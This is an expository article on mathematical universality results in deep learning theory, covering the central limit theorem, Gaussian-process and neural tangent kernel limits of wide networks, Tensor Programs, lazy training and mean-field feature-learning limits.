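# Mathematical universality results in deep learning theory

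## What a universality result says about a network

Universality means that the same value or law appears across a class of systems that differ in their details. *Universality for Mathematical and Physical Systems*, by the mathematician Percy Deift, gives the example of water and vinegar, which have different molecules but flow according to the same equation. Since the 1990s, theorists have looked for such results about artificial neural networks, the trained mathematical functions on which current AI systems run. Networks vary in size, wiring, training data and the random numbers they start from. Many of their measured properties vary too, but some come out the same surprisingly often.

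The simplest universality result is much older than neural networks and shares most of the features and pitfalls of the later results.

### The central limit theorem

Toss a fair coin 100 times and score 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The total has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 5. Now replace each toss with a number picked uniformly between 0 and 1. The total again has a mean of 50, and its standard deviation is √(100/12), or about 2.9. One toss and one uniform number could hardly look less alike, since the toss has two possible values and the number has a continuum of them. The totals are another matter. The chance of 45 to 55 heads, both ends included, is 72.9%. Because heads come in whole numbers, that range really runs from 44.5 to 55.5, which is 1.1 standard deviations either side of the mean. The uniform total lands within 1.1 of its own standard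 deviations 72.8% of the time, and the area under the bell curve over the same stretch is 72.9%. (Quanta Magazine's *The Math That Explains Why Bell Curves Are Everywhere* (2026) has 68% for the coins, which is the area within exactly one standard deviation and leaves out the half-steps at the ends.)

Abraham de Moivre worked out the curve for coins in 18th-century London, where he advised gamblers for money, and Pierre-Simon Laplace extended it far beyond coins in 1810. In modern form, take N independent numbers x₁, …, x_N from any one distribution with mean μ and finite variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation). As N grows without bound,

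As N grows, the probability that (x₁ + … + x_N − Nμ) / (σ√N) is at most t approaches (1/√(2π)) ∫ e^(−u²/2) du, where the integral runs from −∞ to t.

The right-hand side does not depend on the distribution of the summands, because the rescaling accounts for their mean and variance and the limit removes everything else. Someone who has only the rescaled curve cannot tell whether it came from coins, dice or uniform numbers. This makes prediction easier, since forecasting the total doesn't require knowing the mechanism, but it also means that a good forecast is no evidence that anyone has understood the mechanism.

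Three words that recur in results about networks already have a clear meaning in the central limit theorem. The first is *limit*. The theorem describes what happens as N goes to infinity, but any actual sum has finitely many terms, so the accuracy of the approximation depends on how fast the sum converges. For well-behaved summands, the error in the probabilities shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. Even a small error can be large relative to the probability of a rare event. For example, the probability of 100 heads in 100 tosses is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, but the bell curve gives about 2 × 10⁻²³, which is more than ten million times too large.

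An *exponent* is the power in a law of growth or decline. The spread of the total is σ√N, so the exponent of N is 1/2 for both the coins and the uniform numbers. The coefficient σ is 0.5 for the coins and 0.29 for the uniform numbers.

A *universality class* is the set of systems that share the same limiting law or the same exponents, and we can find its boundaries by looking for cases where the theorem fails. *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem* (Amir, 2019) works through the case of infinite variance. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails, and the spread of a sum of N Cauchy numbers grows in proportion to N, not √N. The mean of 10,000 Cauchy numbers is therefore as scattered as a single one. More generally, if the probability of a value x falls off as 1/x^(1+α) with α below 2, the spread of the sum grows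 as N^(1/α). For α = 1/2, going from 100 summands to 10,000 multiplies the spread by 10,000, compared with 10 for coin tosses, and a handful of enormous summands make up most of the total. The theorem can also fail when the summands depend on each other. If every coin toss copied the first one, 100 tosses would give either no heads or 100, and the distribution of the number of heads would not approach a bell curve as N grew.

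Amir also considers the largest of the N numbers instead of their sum. Its distribution, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three other laws, depending on the tails of the original distribution. Uniform and bell-curve numbers therefore belong to the same class for sums but different classes for maxima, so a system's class is defined only for a given quantity.

Physicists mostly use "universality" in a narrower sense, for matter near a critical point, such as the point where a liquid and its vapor become indistinguishable. Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, describes how fluids, certain magnets and two-metal alloys share an exponent of about 0.33, although xenon's critical temperature is 17 °C and neon's is −229 °C. Physicists explain this with the renormalization group, a procedure that repeatedly removes fine detail. A crude model therefore predicts the exponent of a real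 substance in the same class, which is a large part of the appeal for people who study networks. The probabilist Martin Hairer likewise said in a 2017 lecture, the basis for an article in the magazine Plus, that universality justifies the study of toy models.

### A network in a few equations

A neural network is a function f(x; θ). Here x is an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and θ is a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights. The smallest useful example has one hidden layer:

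f(x; θ) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x), with i running from 1 to n.

Each term in the sum is a unit, or neuron. It forms a weighted sum wᵢ · x of the input's coordinates, applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, such as φ(z) = max(0, z), and multiplies the result by aᵢ. The list θ contains all the aᵢ and wᵢ. The width of a layer is the number n of units in it. In deeper networks, the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next, and the depth is the number of layers.

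Training needs a score. Given m examples, each an input xⱼ with a desired output yⱼ, the loss is the average error,

L(θ) = (1/m) Σⱼ ℓ(f(xⱼ; θ), yⱼ), with j running from 1 to m,

where ℓ might be half the squared difference between the output and the target. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ).

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η scales each step in the opposite direction. For example, the model f(x; θ) = θx has a single training example, x = 2 and y = 6, and starts at θ₀ = 1. The output is 2, the loss is 8 and the gradient is −8. With η = 0.1, the next weight is 1.8 and the loss falls to 2.88. Real training does the same with billions of weights. It is called stochastic gradient descent because it usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

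The starting point θ₀ is random. The standard method draws each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the network above needs a standard deviation of about 1. Two runs with different random seeds start and finish with different weights, even on identical data.

The factor 1/√n is the scaling used in the central limit theorem. At the start of training the n terms are random and independent, so with 10,000 units their sum is about 100 times as large as a typical term, and dividing by √10,000 brings it back to the size of one term. The output for any given input then approximately follows a bell curve, almost regardless of how the individual weights are distributed. Theorists built on this to show that wide networks of almost any architecture become kernel methods. But training adjusts all the weights in response to the same data and to one another, so after the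 first step the terms are no longer independent and the theorem no longer applies directly.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient in a network. They argue that networks are hard to understand because they are complex. With so many interacting numbers, some kind of summary is unavoidable.

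### Statistics, features and behavior

Summaries come at different levels, and a universality result at one level need not hold at another.

An aggregate statistic is a number or distribution that averages over many weights, neurons or inputs. One example is the test loss, which is the same average as L(θ) but over examples not used in training. A learned feature is a property of the input that hidden units represent after training but not at initialization. Image networks, for instance, develop units that respond to edges. Behavior is what the trained model outputs on particular inputs, including rare ones and ones unlike its training data. Universality can extend to behavior. Simon and colleagues reproduce a case in which image generators that turn random noise into pictures make nearly identical pictures from the same noise, even though their architectures differ.

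A network's average error doesn't show how it behaves on every input. A network that fails on one input in a million has an error rate 0.0001 percentage points above that of a network that never fails, a difference too small to see on a plot of test error. Aggregate measures don't show which features a network has learned either. One of the best-known aggregate regularities is the scaling law, the steady fall of the loss as models and datasets grow. Simon and colleagues list it among the phenomena that linearized networks reproduce, and the hidden representations of a linearized network do not change during training. A theory can therefore predict the shape of the loss curve correctly without including any learned features.

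Simon and colleagues compare the levels to physics, biology and psychology. Their own program, learning mechanics, is the physics of deep learning and mostly concerns aggregate statistics. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what the parts of a trained network do, is the biology. The study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals is the psychology. They expect all three to be necessary and place learning mechanics farthest from the psychology.

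People who test, repair or regulate AI systems study particular models and need to know when a finding about one applies to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field lacks clear principles for deciding this. Trott tracked attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, in four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with nine random seeds per size. Heads that attend to the preceding token (a word or piece of a word) emerged at around a thousand training steps across seeds and sizes, but their location in the network was much less consistent. A claim about when such heads form would therefore generalize better than a claim about where they form. Other evidence is also mixed. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that the internal representations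 of different language models have a similarity score of 0.875 before the point of decision and 0.274 after it. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, transferred interpretability tools between models in 110 pairs and found that how much transferred depended on the data used to fit the map between the two models.

### Five questions for any claim of universality

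A universality result could settle some of these matters in advance, provided it concerns the right quantity and the right models. Whether it does depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Which quantity is universal?
2. Over which class of systems?
3. In which limit?
4. On what footing: theorem, heuristic derivation, measured regularity or analogy?
5. What breaks it?

A universality result often covers less than its headline suggests. Suppose that for two network designs the loss is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1, but one design has a coefficient 20% larger. The exponent is universal, but the design with the larger coefficient needs about six times as much data to reach the same loss, which is a large difference in practice.

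A universality result always covers a specific class of networks and inputs. A theorem may allow almost any φ but require Gaussian inputs, and images and text are not Gaussian. A regularity found by measurement has, strictly speaking, been established only for the models tested, and it may not hold for others.

Limits need the same care, because a result depends on which quantities go to infinity. Many results let the width grow while the training set stays fixed, but Simon and colleagues note that in practice people train models at widths far smaller than the size of the dataset. The results can still be correct and useful, since the ideal gas law also comes from an infinite limit and works for a real container of gas. However, someone has to check whether they hold for networks of realistic size.

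The examples above differ in how firmly they are established. Tao (2012), writing about complex systems in general in *E pluribus unum*, warned that universality is widely observed but its rigorous foundation is "not yet satisfactory in all cases". The central limit theorem has been proved. Amir rederives it and its heavy-tailed relatives by a heuristic argument he describes as "exact but not rigorous", but a proof exists elsewhere. Physicists had measured the shared exponents of fluids and magnets before they could explain them. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, offer an analogy when they write that scaling laws "invite comparisons to universality and near-critical behavior", and they add that the mechanism is still under investigation.

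Claims of universality most often leave the last question open, though answering it usually reveals more about the mechanism than another confirming example would. For sums, the answers were infinite variance and dependence. For networks, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, start from regularities established in an idealized limit of unlimited parameters, data and computing power, then examine the choices that modify them, including architecture, initialization and learning rate. Some of these choices look trivial on paper, such as whether the one-layer network above uses a factor of 1/√n or 1/n. When the network is very wide, training leaves the hidden representations almost unchanged with 1/√n but changes them with 1/n.

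## Wide networks of almost any architecture become kernel methods

A kernel is a function K(x, x') that gives the similarity of two inputs. A kernel method predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples,

f(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ K(x, xⱼ), with j running from 1 to m,

and learning sets only the m coefficients cⱼ. Because K stays the same throughout, fitting the coefficients is a linear problem, and linear problems are easy to analyze. With the 1/√n scaling, a very wide network turns into a method of this kind. One kernel describes the network before training, and a second describes how training changes it.

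### The untrained network

Suppose that each weight has mean zero and variance v/n, where n is the number of values coming into the unit, and that each unit also adds a random Gaussian constant, its bias, with variance b. Take two inputs, x and x'. A unit in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of each, and if the weights are Gaussian, so is the pair of sums. Their covariance, which measures how strongly they vary together, is

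K₀(x, x') = b + v (x · x')/d,

where d is the number of input coordinates.

A unit in the second layer adds up n terms, each of them a fresh random weight times φ of one first-layer sum. The terms are independent, so the central limit theorem applies and the total approaches a Gaussian. Its covariance for the two inputs is b plus v times the average, over first-layer units, of φ for x times φ for x'. With many units that average settles at its expected value. The same reasoning leads from any layer to the next:

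Kₗ₊₁(x, x') = b + v E[φ(u) φ(u')],

where E means the expected value and u and u' are Gaussian numbers whose variances and covariance are the values of Kₗ. The output is then a Gaussian process, which is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Theorists call this limit the neural network Gaussian process, or NNGP.

For the ReLU nonlinearity, φ(z) = max(0, z), the expected value has a closed form, which Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) give in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*. With v = 2, b = 0 and both variances equal to 1, it reduces to

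Kₗ₊₁(x, x') = (sin ψ + (π − ψ) cos ψ)/π, where cos ψ = Kₗ(x, x').

If the covariance is 0.5, the angle ψ is 60°, or π/3, and the next layer's covariance is (0.866 + 2.094 × 0.5)/π = 0.609. The variances stay at 1. The next two layers raise the covariance to 0.684 and 0.738. As depth goes to infinity, the correlation between every pair of inputs approaches 1.

The kernel also yields predictions without anyone training a network. Conditioning the random function on the training data gives the average prediction

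f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y,

where k(x) lists the similarities of x to the training inputs, K is the matrix of similarities among those inputs, I is the identity matrix, y lists the targets and s² is the assumed variance of the noise in them.

Radford Neal found the correspondence for one hidden layer in 1994 and suggested that something similar might hold for deeper networks, which took more than two decades to prove. Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul published the correct recursion in 2009, but *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) points out an error in their argument. Lee and colleagues derived the deep case by making the layers infinitely wide one at a time, starting with the first. Matthews and colleagues let all the layers widen together, which is closer to practice. This is harder to prove because at any finite width the second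 layer's inputs are only approximately Gaussian, and slow convergence in one layer could in principle disrupt convergence in the next.

Their proof covers any fixed number of layers and any φ that grows no faster than a straight line, as all the common choices do. They also describe a φ that grows faster and turns Gaussian numbers into Cauchy numbers, whose tails are too heavy for the central limit theorem to apply.

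### Training with a frozen kernel

Now let the network train by gradient descent with very small steps, so that the weights change continuously in time. For the squared loss, the chain rule gives

df(x)/dt = −(1/m) Σⱼ Θ(x, xⱼ) (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ),

with Θ(x, x') = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ)(∂f(x')/∂θₚ), summed over all weights.

Θ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if the same small changes in the weights affect the output for both. An error on xⱼ therefore changes the prediction for x in proportion to Θ(x, xⱼ). The equation is exact for a network of any width, but it is normally not very useful because Θ depends on the weights and so changes during training.

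Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that at infinite width Θ does not depend on the random draw of the initial weights and stays constant during training. Training then follows a linear differential equation. The training error along each eigenvector of the m × m matrix of values Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ)/m shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue. At t = 5, less than 1% of the error is left in a direction with λ = 1, but 95% is left in a direction with λ = 0.01. Jacot and colleagues see this as a reason to stop training early, before the network fits the slow directions, which are often noise.

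The limiting NTK has a recursion of its own:

Θₗ₊₁(x, x') = Θₗ(x, x') · v E[φ'(u) φ'(u')] + Kₗ₊₁(x, x'), starting from Θ₀ = K₀,

where φ' is the derivative of φ. The first term comes from training the lower layers and the second from training the last one. For the ReLU example with one hidden layer, the value is 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.609 = 0.942, compared with 2 for an input and itself. On a scale where identical inputs score 1, the pair has a similarity of 0.47 under the NTK and 0.61 under the NNGP.

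The output can change while the kernel doesn't, as in the network with one hidden layer whose output is the sum of n terms aᵢφ(wᵢ · x)/√n. Suppose this network has n = 10,000 ReLU units and standard normal weights, x has length 1, and the output is 1 below its target. With a learning rate of 1, the first gradient step changes aᵢ by φ(wᵢ · x)/100 and wᵢ · x by aᵢφ'(wᵢ · x)/100. If a unit has aᵢ = 1 and wᵢ · x = 1, both increase to 1.01, and its term in the output grows from 0.01 to 0.0102, a change of 0.0002. About half the units are inactive for this input and their terms don't change, so the average change over all units is 0.0001. All the changes move the output toward the target, so across 10,000 units they add up to 1 and the output reaches the target. If their signs were random, they would add up to about 0.01.

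In general, each weight moves by order 1/√n and the output moves by order 1. Since every hidden unit is within about 1% of where it began, the gradients that make up Θ have hardly changed, and the next step starts from almost the same kernel. *Tensor Programs IIb* (Yang and Littwin, 2021) works through the same case.

This regime is called lazy training, and it can also occur without large width. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) traced it to the scale of the model's output. If any smooth model's output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number α, a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the data, so the model stays in the region where its linear approximation is accurate. For a network with one hidden layer of width n and an output factor α(n), the paper showed that training becomes lazy whenever n·α(n) grows without bound. The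 factor 1/√n meets this condition, but 1/n does not and leads to the mean-field limit, in which features change.

### What counts as an architecture

These proofs were for fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Proofs for convolutional networks soon followed, but researchers were inventing architectures faster than anyone could analyze them. Yang (2019) remarked in *Tensor Programs I* that with one paper for each architecture, "theory will never catch up to practice".

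The layer-by-layer argument also fails for some architectures. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and applies the same weight matrix W at every step. From the second step on, the vector that W multiplies depends on W, so W can no longer be treated as newly drawn at random.

Yang's solution was a small programming language, Netsor, for writing down what a network computes. A program starts with random matrices and vectors and adds new vectors line by line, using three operations:

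- multiply a vector by a random matrix;
- form a linear combination of vectors that are approximately Gaussian;
- apply a function to vectors coordinate by coordinate.

A program may use the same matrix any number of times. An extended version lets the function depend on averages over a layer, which layer normalization and attention require. In the theorem, an architecture is anything that can be written in this language. Yang showed that this includes convolutional, recurrent and graph networks, skip connections, pooling, normalization, attention and any combination of them.

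The Master Theorem applies to every such program. As the width grows, the coordinates of each vector behave like independent draws from a single distribution, and averages over them converge to fixed numbers that one can compute from the text of the program. If two vectors h and h' pass through the same random matrix, the covariance between the results is proportional to the average product of the corresponding coordinates of h and h', and it is zero if the matrices are different. For a fully connected network, these rules reproduce the recursion for K. Yang also tested them on a recurrent network of width 1,000, given two sentences as input, and its final outputs matched the predicted Gaussian.

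Training adds another complication because backpropagation multiplies gradients by the transpose Wᵀ of each weight matrix W. Suppose a computation multiplies a vector x by Wᵀ and then by W. Each coordinate of WWᵀx includes the matching coordinate of x multiplied by the sum of the squared entries in the corresponding row of W. With weight variance 1/n, that sum is close to 1, so the result is x plus Gaussian noise. If W and Wᵀ were independent, only the noise would remain. In *Tensor Programs II* (2020), Yang extended the language to transposes and showed that the NTK of a freshly initialized network converges for all these architectures.

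Yang and Littwin then wrote the whole training run as one program, in which each gradient step adds more lines. They proved that the NTK stays constant during training for every architecture in the class, so the network trains as a kernel method. The depth, data and number of steps must stay fixed while the width grows.

*Tensor Programs IIb* calls a statement architecturally universal if it holds for any "reasonable" architecture, meaning any that can be expressed in a Tensor Program. The paper expects this to cover future architectures too. That is reasonable, since most new designs rearrange matrix multiplications and simple functions, but it depends on what Tensor Programs can express, and someone still has to write each new design as one.

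In attention, the central component of transformers, the limit also depends on how scores are scaled. An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions in a text, as the dot product of two vectors with n entries. The usual design divides the score by √n, which keeps it random and of order 1. Yang's theorem covers transformers, but its Gaussian limit requires dividing by n instead. As *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) explains, all the scores then go to zero as n grows, so in the limit an untrained head gives every position equal weight. With the usual scaling, according to *Infinite attention* (2020), a single head's output converges to a Gaussian with a random variance, so its overall distribution is not Gaussian.

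### Which kernel is another matter

Wide networks of all these architectures converge to kernel methods, but the kernel varies. It differs between architectures, and even among fully connected networks, Jacot and colleagues' limiting NTK depends on the nonlinearity, the depth and the variance of the initial weights.

Lee and colleagues tested NNGP kernels with many combinations of weight and bias variance and found that the choice has a large effect on accuracy. With tanh, an S-shaped nonlinearity, deep kernels fall into two phases. Different inputs become more alike from layer to layer in one phase, while similar inputs drift apart in the other. Test accuracy was high near the boundary between the phases and fell toward chance for deep kernels far from it. All these kernels belong to the same universality class, so knowing that a network belongs to the class is almost no help in predicting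 how well it will do on a task.

Within a single architecture, though, a second kind of universality does determine the kernel. The limit mostly doesn't depend on the distribution of the individual weights, just as sums of coin flips and sums of uniform random numbers both approach a bell curve. Boris Hanin proved this for deep networks in 2023, but without a rate of convergence. Three works from 2026 supply rates.

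Balasubramanian and Ross (2026), in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, allow general weight distributions with enough finite moments and any Lipschitz φ (one whose slope stays bounded). For h hidden layers with widths proportional to n, their bound on the distance to the Gaussian limit shrinks roughly as n to the power −(1/6)ʰ. With three hidden layers the exponent is −1/216, so raising the width from 1 to 10,000 lowers the bound by about 4%. The true error is probably much smaller. Balasubramanian and Ross presume the best possible rate is 1/√n and attribute their slower rate to the method of proof.

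Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026), in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, obtain a convergence rate of 1/√n for smoother nonlinearities with Gaussian biases. They use the Lindeberg exchange principle, a century-old method of proving the central limit theorem. It replaces the network's weights, for example weights of plus or minus 1/√n, with Gaussian weights of the same mean and variance, one layer at a time. In a Taylor expansion of the resulting change, the first- and second-order terms cancel because the means and variances match. The third-order terms have size n^(−3/2) per weight, and with n weights feeding a unit they add up to 1/√n.

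In the inner layers, the standard version of the argument multiplies this error by the cube of the next layer's width, which makes the resulting bound useless. Giovagnini and colleagues remove this factor by using the later layers, which are already Gaussian by then and smooth out the differences.

The first-layer weights and the biases are exceptions. A first-layer unit sums over a fixed number of input coordinates, and a bias is a single number, so the shapes of their distributions still affect the limit as width grows. Giovagnini and colleagues require both to be Gaussian.

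The third work, *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026), extends the rate to other architectures. It proves an error of order 1/√n for any Netsor program with Lipschitz nonlinearities, and adds an extension meant for attention. The Master Theorem had left this rate open. Wherever the bound is tight, making the network a hundred times wider reduces the error tenfold. But the weights must be Gaussian, so neither this theorem nor the exchange argument covers all architectures and all weight distributions together. Both also concern untrained networks, though Agazzi and colleagues refer to a bound for shallow networks after some training.

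### Heavy tails, shared randomness and depth

Infinite variance and dependence break the central limit theorem for networks, as they do for sums. Balasubramanian and Ross list several works on weights with infinite variance, for which the outputs can converge to stable processes, the heavy-tailed analogues of Gaussian processes. If the weights leaving a unit share a random variance, the limit can be a mixture of Gaussian processes. A narrow layer in the middle of the network also prevents a Gaussian limit, because the sum over its units has few terms.

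Depth is the more practical problem, because large networks grow deeper as well as wider. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) reviews two problems that depth causes. If depth grows in proportion to width, or faster, the NTK remains random, and two networks with different seeds train with different kernels. Expansions in powers of 1/n capture part of this effect. If width goes to infinity first and depth afterwards, the kernel is deterministic but degenerate. As in the ReLU example, it treats all distinct inputs as equally similar, and the trained network's predictions at new points no longer depend on the data. The paper also shows that the predictor remains useful if depth and training time grow at suitable rates with the size of the dataset.

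### What fixed features cost

In the lazy limit, the network learns no features, because each unit changes by only a vanishing amount during training. A unit that responds to cars after training must already have done so by chance at initialization.

A counting argument shows how much data kernel methods can need. Let the inputs be lists of 100 coordinates, each +1 or −1 at random, and let the target be the product of three of the coordinates. There are 161,700 such products, and they are uncorrelated with one another. A kernel method with m training examples can only produce linear combinations of the m functions K(x, xⱼ). Whatever the kernel, these m functions can account for at most m/161,700 of the variance of the targets on average, which is about 6% for 10,000 examples.

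A kernel could favor one particular triple at the expense of the others, but the kernel of a fully connected network treats all triples alike, because its values don't change when the coordinates of all inputs are reordered in the same way. Yet the data contain enough information to identify the right triple, since a program that checked every triple would find it from a few dozen examples.

The argument doesn't apply when training changes a network's features, because the functions the network can combine change too. The number of examples such a network needs depends on the target and the training method. In a small test, Chizat and colleagues trained a network of 50 units on 1,000 examples, with 100-dimensional inputs and targets generated by a network of three hidden units. Raising the variance of the initial weights pushed training into the lazy regime, and the test error rose until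 it matched that of the linearized model.

Chizat and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. A wide ResNet, a convolutional design with skip connections, reached 91.0% test accuracy with ordinary training and 56.7% in the lazy regime. This gap overstates the value of learned features because the lazy network had not finished fitting its training images. It classified only 55.0% of them correctly, which they attribute to the poor conditioning of the linearized problem. Another method with fixed random features scored 84.2%, about 7 points below ordinary training.

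Fixed features also limit transfer, the practice of training a network on one task and adapting it to another with less data. An online post, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, argues that a network in the lazy limit carries almost nothing over to the second task, because training on the first leaves its kernel unchanged and shifts only the starting point of the regression.

St-Arnaud and colleagues object to the phrase "no features". They find that although each hidden unit's change vanishes as the network widens, the combined change of the whole layer does not. For example, the activations of 10,000 units of order 1 form a vector of length about 100. If each activation moves by 0.01, the vector moves by about 1. This can change the output by 1 because the movement lines up with the output weights. But it is only 1% of the vector's length, so the similarities between inputs,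 on which further learning depends, barely change. This doesn't count as feature learning by the usual definition, but the objection is a fair caution against assuming that the hidden layers do nothing.

### Where the kernel still predicts well

The infinite-width limit often predicts how well finite networks generalize. In experiments by Lee and colleagues in 2017, the NNGP scored 55.7% on CIFAR-10 with 45,000 training images, compared with 53.1% for the best fully connected ReLU network they trained. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the NNGP scored 98.8% and the network 98.6%. Matthews and colleagues compared Gaussian processes with finite networks under exact Bayesian inference and found close agreement on five of six small datasets.

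These were fully connected networks, which are poor at recognizing images. St-Arnaud and colleagues summarize a broader comparison, *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), as finding that NTKs often outperform finite networks but usually do worse than conventional convolutional ones. The difficulty of the task seems to matter too. An experiment cited in the discussion below the online post compared ordinary training with the kernel solution for the same finite networks. The kernel solution did worse by 0.5% on MNIST, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on a subset of ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Widening the networks narrowed the gap but did not close it.

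Fine-tuning is the most interesting case for current practice. A model already trained on a large dataset may need only small weight changes for a new task, so a linear approximation around its current weights can be accurate. The resulting kernel contains the features learned in earlier training, which a random network's kernel lacks. The same discussion describes a study by Maddox and colleagues, who trained a network on one task and used its NTK to make predictions on others. They noted that the first stage was unnecessary in theory but helped the network learn good representations in practice. Lazy training may therefore describe the second stage well, using features learned in the first.

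## Infinite-width limits in which features change

The lazy regime depends on the factor 1/√n in front of the output sum. Replacing it with 1/n turns the output into an average over units,

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x), with i running from 1 to n.

In the earlier example, with 10,000 ReLU units and an output 1 below its target, the gradient for aᵢ is now proportional to φ(wᵢ · x)/10,000 instead of φ(wᵢ · x)/100. At the old learning rate of 1, a gradient step would move the output by only 0.0001, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to the width. At a rate of 10,000, the first step changes aᵢ by φ(wᵢ · x) and wᵢ · x by aᵢφ'(wᵢ · x). If a unit has aᵢ = 1 and wᵢ · x = 1, both increase to 2. Before, both increased only to 1.01, but each unit now has to move a hundred times as far because it has a hundredth of its former influence on the output.

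The network's linear approximation fails over a step of this size. It predicts that the output will reach the target, but the output moves only about 91% of the way. A quarter of the units that responded to x have switched off because their negative aᵢ pulled wᵢ · x below zero, so the next step starts from a different kernel.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, show that under the 1/n scaling, activations change by order 1 during training however wide the network is. The similarity of two inputs, averaged over the hidden units, therefore changes too. The scaling also removes the random function that an untrained network computes. The untrained network's output is an average of many independent terms with mean zero, so it converges to zero for every input as the width grows.

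### A flow of neurons

The NTK describes training without reference to individual units. With the 1/n scaling the units matter, but only through their distribution. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, treat the parameters of each unit as a single point θᵢ = (aᵢ, wᵢ), so that the network is a cloud of n points. Write σ(x; θ) for aφ(w · x). The expected squared error is then

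R = E[y²] + (2/n) Σᵢ V(θᵢ) + (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ U(θᵢ, θⱼ),

where V(θ) = −E[y σ(x; θ)] is low for a unit that correlates with the target, and U(θ, θ') = E[σ(x; θ) σ(x; θ')] is high for two units that do the same job. Swapping two units changes nothing. As n grows and the steps shrink, the density ρ of the cloud follows

∂ρ/∂t = 2 ∇ · (ρ ∇Ψ), with Ψ(θ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ') ρ(θ') dθ'.

Each unit moves downhill on the landscape Ψ, and the positions of all the units determine the shape of that landscape.

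The width does not appear in this equation. Mei and colleagues proved that the equation approximates stochastic gradient descent when the number of units is much larger than the number of parameters per unit, provided the steps are small enough and training uses each example only once. They also tested it on a network of 800 units that learned to distinguish two 40-dimensional Gaussian clouds with the same center but different spreads. Histograms of the units' weight lengths during training closely matched the equation's numerical solution.

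The universality here is narrower than in the kernel limit. For the untrained networks of the previous section, the limit depended on the distribution of most weights only through its variance. Here the limit depends on the whole initial distribution, because the flow starts from it. It also depends on the data and the nonlinearity, through V and U. Networks of all large widths follow the same equation, but its solution depends on the task.

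Although the error R is a convex function of ρ, descent may not find the best solution, because units cannot jump. If the cloud is in two separate pieces, the share of units in each stays fixed while they remain apart. In *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, Chizat and Bach (2018) showed that the flow reaches a global minimum if it converges, a unit's output scales in a regular way with its parameters (as it does for ReLU), and the initial cloud is spread widely enough. They give no speed of convergence. Two other pairs, Grant Rotskoff with Eric Vanden-Eijnden and Justin Sirignano with Konstantinos Spiliopoulos, independently derived the same many-unit limit in 2018.

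In a small experiment in *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry and Lauren trained a wide network on two-dimensional inputs, and its units settled into a cloverleaf. They then trained 2,048 new units separately, each reacting only to the finished network as a fixed background. Together the new units reproduced the cloverleaf and had a very similar loss, as expected if units cooperate only through the average to which they all contribute. When the background came from a network closer to the kernel regime, the new units did not match it.

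It is harder to determine how long a finite network stays close to the flow, since small deviations can build up during training. In *Mean-field analysis of polynomial-width two-layer neural network beyond finite time horizon*, Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) showed that for some targets that depend on a single direction in the input, a network stays close to the flow throughout training with a number of units polynomial in the size of the problem.

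### Fixed kernel or changing features

Deeper networks have square weight matrices between their hidden layers, so there are more scalings to choose. Yang and Hu describe each parameterization of a network of width n by a few exponents. A layer's weights are multiplied by n^(−a) and initialized with standard deviation n^(−b), and the learning rate is ηn^(−c). They exclude unstable parameterizations, in which activations or outputs grow without bound as the width grows, and trivial ones, in which the output never changes. Every remaining parameterization has an infinite-width limit in which either the last hidden layer's representation can change by order 1 or the network trains as a kernel method with a fixed kernel, but not both.

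The network with one hidden layer shows why no limit falls between kernel methods and feature learning. Let the output factor be n^(−s), with s between 1/2 and 1, and let the learning rate be n^(2s−1) so that the output still moves by order 1. Each unit then moves by about n^(s−1), which at a width of 10,000 is 0.01 for s = 1/2, 0.1 for s = 3/4 and 1 for s = 1. For any s below 1, this movement goes to zero as n grows, however slowly, so the limit is a kernel method. But a movement of 0.1 is noticeable in a real network, so finite networks can learn features to any degree even though the theorem sorts their limits into two kinds.

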